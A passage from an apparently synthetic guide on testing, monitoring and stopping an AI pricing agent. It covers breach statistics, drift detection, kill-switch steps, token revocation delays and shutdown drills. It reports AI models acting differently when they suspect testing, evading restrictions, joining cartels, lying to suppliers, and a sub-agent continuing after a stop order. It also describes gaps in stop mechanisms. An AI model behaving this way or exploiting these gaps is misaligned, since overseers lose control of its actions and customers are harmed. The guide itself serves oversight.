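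A language model may suspect during simulation that it is being tested. Once the agent sets real prices, the retailer can check how much that suspicion affected its behavior by giving a copy of the agent the same inputs in the simulation and comparing the two sets of prices. If they differ by more than the usual variation between runs, the simulation was a poor guide to the agent's live behavior.

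Some effects appear only in a wider release. Rivals may ignore 200 changed prices but respond to 20,000, and warehouses come under strain only when demand shifts across the whole range. The retailer should therefore treat the wider release as another test, adding one group of 2,000 items at a time and leaving some items on the old method for comparison.

### How much clean running is enough

A breach here means a change that passes the policy check although the mandate's purpose rules it out, such as the cut that matched a rival's smaller kettle. Suppose each change has the same small chance p of being a breach, and no breach makes another more likely. The chance of seeing none in n changes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n changes without a breach, therefore:

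**Breach rate < 3/n, with 95% confidence**

An agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean run.

The retailer wants to show that its agent commits fewer than one breach a week. The agent makes 560,000 changes a week, so the breach rate must be below 1 in 560,000. Showing this takes 3 × 560,000, or 1.68 million, changes without a breach, which is 21 days at 80,000 a day. In general, showing that there is fewer than one breach in a given period takes three such periods without a breach, so showing fewer than one a year would take three years.

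At this volume, even a tiny breach rate can produce several breaches a day. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. That misconduct is different from a pricing breach, but if 0.01% of the retailer's price changes were breaches, it would have eight a day.

A change can count as clean only if a person or an automated check has checked it. The live group makes 800 changes a day, all reviewed, or 16,800 in 21 days. If none is a breach, the rate is below 3 in 16,800, which would still allow 100 breaches a week across the full range. With only 200 items in the live group, reaching 1.68 million checked changes would take more than five years. The shadow run can produce that many, but it can only test for breaches that an automatic comparison can recognise, for example by looking up the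 size of each matched product.

If one breach occurs, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the retailer needs 33 days in total, with no second breach, to support the same claim. It must not restart the count and wait for 21 clean days, because an agent that commits one breach a week will produce a clean stretch that long by chance after about 19 weeks on average. The retailer should restart the count only when it has changed the agent.

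#### Why related errors make this optimistic

A pricing agent's errors are rarely independent, although the formula assumes they are. One bad feed of rivals' prices can spoil a whole six-hour round of 20,000 changes. In that case, 21 days provide 84 trials, one for each round, instead of 1.68 million. If all 84 rounds are clean, the retailer has shown only that probably no more than about 3.6% of rounds will be bad, or one a week, and each bad round could contain 20,000 wrong prices.

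Other causes recur even less often. If a supplier sends new costs every Monday, 21 days contain three Mondays, and an agent that mishandled the new costs 63% of the time would have a 5% chance of handling all three correctly. Those 21 days might also include no Christmas rush or feed failure. The retailer should count how many times each risky situation has occurred, and recreate the missing ones in a replay or simulation.

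### Widening and narrowing the mandate

The retailer should write down its conditions for each step before the tests begin, because a profitable result makes it tempting to excuse a fault. They might be:

| Step | Conditions |
|---|---|
| From simulation to shadow run | The policy check refused every forbidden change that staff planted, and prices stayed near the competitive level against several kinds of rival |
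| From shadow run to 200 live items | 21 days on all items with no breach found, and no more than 30 approval requests a day |
| From 200 to 2,000 items | Four weeks in which reviewers checked every change and found no breach, with profit not clearly below the comparison group's |
| From 2,000 to 20,000 items, one group at a time | Eight weeks for the first group, including a supplier's price rise and a feed failure, with no increase in complaints or late deliveries |

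These conditions apply to the number of items, but a company can also widen a mandate by raising a limit or adding a permission. It should make only one change at a time. If the retailer adds 1,800 items and raises the automatic limit from 10% to 15% in the same week, nobody will know which change caused a new problem.

The retailer should require much less evidence to narrow the agent's mandate than to widen it. One breach is enough to move the affected category back a stage, even if the retailer lost nothing, since the next one may be expensive. The retailer should also narrow the mandate if approval requests take more than the hour a day Ortiz has for them, or if the policy check suddenly refuses a much larger share of changes without explanation. It can cut the automatic limit from 10% to 5%, reduce the number of items, or return to a shadow run. It should widen the mandate again only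 when the approved conditions are met.

### When the underlying model changes

A new model can reverse an earlier result, good or bad. Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena game and Opus 5.5 in none, but Opus 5.5 made less money. GPT-6 Astra never lied to suppliers, while GPT-6 Sol did. A record of clean changes therefore applies only to the version of the agent that made them, and the count returns to zero when the model changes.

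Settings matter too. When Andon Labs reduced Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from "Max" to "High", its performance jumped.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model, or its version | Replay, simulation and the 21-day shadow run, then the live groups, starting from 200 items |
| The instructions, or the reasoning setting | Replay, simulation and a shadow run |
| A tool or data source | A review of permissions, planted faults that involve the new item, and a shadow run |
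| A limit in the mandate | Planted forbidden changes and a replay |

The retailer doesn't have to rebuild the policy check or the database permissions, because they don't depend on the model. It should still run the planted changes through them again, because a new model may send requests in a different form or try a different route after a refusal.

Retesting is slow compared with the pace of releases. Anthropic published its system card for Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, and Andon had results for Opus 5.5 two months later. A retailer that adopted every release would spend about a third of its time on shadow runs alone, so it would probably do better to skip some. When it does switch, the old model can keep setting live prices while the new one runs in shadow on the same data. Staff can then review the items where their prices differ most.

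Staged testing doesn't work if the vendor replaces the model without notice. The contract should let the retailer stay on a named version until it has finished testing the new one, and the policy check can block changes made by any version not listed in the agent's register entry.

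## Monitoring the agent, stopping it and undoing its changes

An agent that passed every test can still go wrong months later, for example when a supplier changes its data format. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, the technology consultant Sultan Meghji describes the worst case as a drifting model that makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day and goes unnoticed for months because nobody set up measurements to catch them.

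### What to measure

The retailer can take a normal level for each measure from the weeks when reviewers checked every change. The levels here are invented.

| Measure | Normal level | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that the policy check refuses | 1% | A rise suggests bad data; a fall to zero may mean the check has stopped working |
| Items priced at one of the mandate's limits | 3% | A rise suggests that the objective conflicts with the mandate |
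| Average profit per unit | $14 | A fall suggests mistaken cuts; a rise without lower costs may be collusion |
| Complaints per 10,000 orders | 20 | A rise suggests late deliveries or overcharging |
| Difference in delivery time between the fastest and slowest districts | 2 hours | A wider gap suggests that the agent keeps too little stock near some customers |

These figures should come from data that the agent can't alter. For example, costs should come from suppliers' invoices. The retailer should also split each measure by product group and region. If a region with 5% of the customers pays 10% too much, the overall average price rises by only 0.5%.

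Complaints are a slow way to detect problems, because a customer has to notice one and write in. They are also little help in finding prices that are too low, since few customers complain about being undercharged.

### Detecting a slow drift

A circuit breaker catches sudden changes but can miss a small loss that continues every day. The cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations until they are too large to be chance. To detect a fall in profit per unit, the retailer calculates each day:

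**New sum = previous sum + (normal profit − today's profit) − allowance**

If the result is negative, the sum returns to zero. The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up in the sum. It is usually half the smallest change worth catching. The retailer wants to catch a fall of 50 cents, so it sets the allowance at 25 cents. It sets the alarm threshold at $2.00.

| Day | Profit per unit | Shortfall from $14.00 | Shortfall minus allowance | Sum |
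|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.45 | $0 |
| 2 | $13.60 | $0.40 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| 3 | $14.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.35 | $0 |
| 4 | $13.50 | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| 5 | $13.20 | $0.80 | $0.55 | $0.80 |
| 6 | $13.70 | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.85 |
| 7 | $13.30 | $0.70 | $0.45 | $1.30 |
| 8 | $13.60 | $0.40 | $0.15 | $1.45 |
| 9 | $13.10 | $0.90 | $0.65 | $2.10 (alarm) |

No single day looks alarming, and an alert triggered only by a day below $12.50 would have missed the drift. The sum was last at zero on day 3, so the drift probably began on day 4, and staff can focus on the price changes made around then.

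A lower alarm threshold catches a drift sooner but gives more false alarms. If daily profit per unit normally varies with a standard deviation of 50 cents, and each day is independent of the last, the averages are roughly:

| Alarm threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay in catching a 50-cent fall |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 118 days | 6.4 days |
| $2.00 | 336 days | 8.4 days |
| $2.50 | 930 days | 10.4 days |

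Suppose a group of 2,000 items sells 144,000 units a day, or three an hour for each item. A 50-cent fall costs $72,000 a day. Lowering the threshold from $2.00 to $1.50 would save $144,000 on each real drift but add about two false alarms a year. That is worthwhile if somebody only has to investigate each alarm. But a retailer that tests five measures in each of ten groups would get about 155 false alarms a year from its 50 tests at the lowest threshold. It should use that threshold only for the measures where delay is expensive.

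The normal value needs to stay fixed between reviews. If the system recalculates it every week from recent sales, it will shift along with any slow drift. Profit also changes with the seasons, so the retailer can apply the test to the difference in profit between the agent's items and those still priced the old way. The retailer should run a second sum to catch rises.

### Deciding to stop

An alarm achieves little if nobody knows who should act on it. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's monitor flagged a training run within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and people were confused about whether to stop it. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. The same delay would cost the retailer $81,000 in the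 case of the earlier kitchenware fault, which lost $32,400 an hour.

Stopping the pricing agent by mistake costs much less than leaving it running when it is faulty. At 50 cents of lost profit for each missed change, an hour without the agent costs about $1,700. The retailer should therefore let anyone on duty stop the agent, but let only its owner, Dana Ortiz, restart it.

Some alarms don't require stopping the agent completely. Meghji recommends first slowing a system down, then restricting it, then requiring human approval, and only then shutting it off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a tool that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The retailer might respond to a drift of 50 cents a unit by cutting the agent's automatic limit from 10% to 5% while staff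 investigate. If thousands of prices are wrong, the retailer should stop the agent completely.

### The stopping order

1. Block writes. The policy check and the warehouse system refuse every change from the agent. This takes seconds and works even if the agent still has a valid token.
2. Revoke credentials. Staff cancel the agent's certificate, its tokens and its authority to act for Sam Reid and others, in case the block missed a system.
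3. Stop sub-agents and queued jobs. Both may continue without the main agent.
4. Restore the last approved prices or allocation. If staff did this before the first three steps, the agent could overwrite their corrections.
5. Switch to the fallback rule, which sets prices and orders stock until Ortiz restarts the agent.

The third step is easy to miss because the screen may already show that the agent has stopped. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose main interface acknowledges the order to stop while a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. At the retailer, a price cut scheduled for midnight might be in a queue that uses its own login, so revoking the agent's credentials would not cancel the price cut.

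With the version numbers that Shajari proposes, the program that empties the queue could reject every change approved before the stop. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may have to cut the network connections between agents and the infrastructure running their models, as well as stop the agents' own processes.

The agent's own limits can prevent it from restoring a price. If it has lowered the kettle's price from $54 to $40 over several days, putting it back would be a 35% rise, which the limits forbid. The retailer therefore needs a separate restoring program with its own identity, which can write only prices from a saved, approved list. The list should date from before the fault began, which the cumulative sum helps staff identify. In the example, they would restore the prices from day 3. They should first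 compare those prices with current costs, in case a supplier has raised its prices since.

### Why token lifetime matters

Revoking an agent's credential may not end its access immediately. Many systems accept any token that has a valid signature and has not expired, without checking whether it has been revoked. The agent can't get a new token, but it can keep using the old one until it expires.

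**Further changes = changes per second × seconds until the token stops working**

The retailer's agent normally makes nearly one change a second, but a faulty loop might make 50. If the agent's token stays valid for 15 minutes after the alarm, it can make 45,000 more changes (50 a second for 900 seconds), enough to reprice every item twice.

The retailer can shorten this period by issuing tokens that expire sooner, or the systems that receive the agent's requests can check each request against a central list of cancelled tokens. Microsoft recommends that each receiving system check permissions again on every request instead of trusting the program that coordinates the agent.

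| Method | Longest delay | Further changes at 50 a second | Requests to the access system on a normal day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute tokens | 15 minutes | 45,000 | 96 |
| 10-minute tokens | 10 minutes | 30,000 | 144 |
| 1-minute tokens | 1 minute | 3,000 | 1,440 |
| Revocation list, with each answer reused for 35 seconds | 35 seconds | 1,750 | About 2,500 |
| Revocation list, with a new check for every call | Almost none | A few already in progress | 80,000 |

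OpenAI's Control Room, introduced in November 2026 for its research systems, shows why even frequent checks can leave a delay. Each time a job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job may continue. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that a stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores the results of recent checks to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. Control Room stops a model from producing more output, so if the retailer used a similar tool, it would still have to deal with price changes already in the queue.

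A revocation list also creates a new point of failure. If the list is unavailable, the company must either refuse every call or let calls through unchecked. Control Room refuses them. The retailer should do the same for price changes, since freezing prices for an hour costs only about $1,700. The choice is harder for a system that dispatches ambulances.

The list works only after someone has noticed a problem, whereas a short-lived token expires anyway. At 80,000 changes a day, the retailer can easily use both. Its policy check already examines every change, so it can consult the list at the same time, and the ten-minute tokens limit the damage in any system that doesn't check the list.

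### What the retailer can restore and what it can only compensate

Stopping the agent doesn't undo its earlier changes. The retailer can reverse some of them, but others have affected people in ways it can only try to make up for.

| What happened | What the retailer can restore | What it can only compensate or absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong price on the website | The old price, within seconds | Sales made in the meantime |
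| Order not yet shipped | The stock, if the terms allow cancellation | The customer's inconvenience |
| Completed sale at too low a price | Nothing | Its own lost profit |
| Completed sale at too high a price | Nothing | The overcharge, through a refund |
| Stock sent to the wrong warehouse | The stock, after another two-day transfer | Freight costs and late orders |
| Missed shift | The worker's place in future schedules | Lost pay |
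| Late delivery | Nothing | The delay, through a refund or voucher |

Restoring the prices after three hours of the kitchenware fault would not recover any of the $97,200 already lost. If the agent had instead charged $5.40 too much, the retailer could use its audit record to find and refund every buyer without waiting for complaints.

Money is a poorer remedy for lost work. Suppose the agent wrongly stops offering deliveries to a courier for a week. The retailer can pay him the €400 he would have earned, but the money may arrive after he has missed a rent payment.

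A company can make more of its agent's actions reversible by delaying their final step. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, as quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*. The retailer could wait two hours before shipping any item whose price has fallen by more than 5% that day. It could then cancel orders for a $5.25 kettle while the goods were still in the warehouse. The delay would rarely endanger the promise of two-day delivery, though some evening orders would miss the last van.

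### When stopping does harm

When a pricing agent stops, its last prices stay in place and customers can keep buying. But stock, staff and computing capacity need new decisions as demand changes. Suppose a warehouse has 30 kettles, sells ten a day and has none on the way. If a transfer takes two days, somebody has to request one within a day of the agent stopping, or the warehouse will run out. There is even less time when the agent manages servers. If somebody stops it at five in the morning, the website may have only enough servers for the night when the day's customers arrive.

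An abrupt stop can also interrupt a change halfway. If the agent has subtracted 300 kettles from one warehouse's records but not yet added them to another's, the website will show 300 fewer than the retailer owns. Meghji similarly writes that, at a bank, taking an agent offline in the middle of payments or fraud screening, with no fallback, is "its own operational incident".

An allocation agent's fallback rule should therefore start as soon as the agent is blocked. The stopping program should complete or reverse any half-finished transfer. It should also restore the last approved targets, such as 50 kettles in stock or on the way, rather than yesterday's stock figures, because customers have already bought some of that stock. If the agent is quickly emptying warehouses, though, staff should block it immediately and repair the records afterwards.

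### A drill, and how to pass it

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", which checks that an agent can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything. It recommends running the drill with agents working as a team. Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* suggests giving a test agent several harmless changes to make, including one in a queue, and withdrawing its permission halfway through.

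The retailer could create 100 dummy items in its live systems, hidden from customers. The agent would start repricing them, hand 20 to a sub-agent, schedule one price change for midnight and begin a mock stock transfer in which no goods move. Ortiz would then trigger an alarm without warning the person on duty.

The time allowed depends on what a real fault would cost. At $32,400 an hour, the retailer reaches its acceptable loss of $10,000 in about 18 minutes. If detection takes three minutes, staff have 15 to restore the prices. The agent passes only if it meets every condition:

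| What to check | Pass |
|---|---|
| Time from alarm to blocked writes | 5 minutes or less |
| Price changes by the agent after the block | None in the database's own log |
| The agent's old token, tried on every system it could use | Refused everywhere |
| The sub-agent and the midnight change | No effect by the next morning |
| The 100 prices | All match the approved list within 15 minutes of the alarm |
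| The half-finished transfer | Total stock unchanged |
| The fallback rule | Working on all 100 items within 30 minutes |
| Refunds and other services | No interruption |

Someone who did not build the agent should check the results of the drill, using the logs of the receiving systems. If the retailer fails any part of the drill, it should fix the fault and repeat the drill before expanding what the agent is allowed to do. It should also run a drill whenever the agent gets a new tool or credential. Once a year, staff could run a warehouse on the fallback rule for a full day to find out whether they can still manage without the agent.

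### How quickly organisations can stop their agents

Most organisations don't know how quickly they could stop an AI system. In the largest independent survey, ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security staff, asked over 3,400 people how quickly they could halt one after a security incident. Of these, 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within an hour and 7% said it would take longer. In the European part of the poll, 59% did not know and 21% said they could do it within half an hour. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% have a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems.

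The poll covers AI systems of all kinds, and the times are what respondents believe, not measurements. ISACA also sells AI training, although it has less to gain from a particular answer than a company selling shutdown software would. Even an hour would be slow, because an agent making 50 changes a second could make 180,000 in that time.

American Banker's headline figure of 72% is misleading. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, asked 230 US bankers where their bank was least prepared. The headline combines the 34% who chose kill switches with the 38% who chose reporting AI failures to regulators. A bank could have a kill switch and still be less prepared in that area than in others.

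Vendors' surveys also suggest that stopping is slow and mostly manual:

- Salt Labs, part of a security company, found that 17.5% of over 380 professionals could automatically stop an agent that misbehaved, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*. Most had to step in by hand or take the whole application offline.
- In a Harris Poll for the AI company Dataiku, 68% of British chief information officers thought it would take over 24 hours to identify a rogue agent and limit its impact, as TechRadar's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* reports.
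- A company press release carried by the newswire AAP puts at 30% the share of organisations with robust, tested ways to reverse an agent's harmful actions.

The Dataiku figure looks far worse than ISACA's partly because it includes the time needed to find the agent.

There are few examples of how long it takes to stop an agent, and they come from specialists. According to Eurasia Review, the UK AI Security Institute ended a set of test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers in July 2026. OpenAI's September run continued for two and a half hours after the alert. Neither case involved prices or stock, and no retailer has published how long it took to stop a pricing agent.
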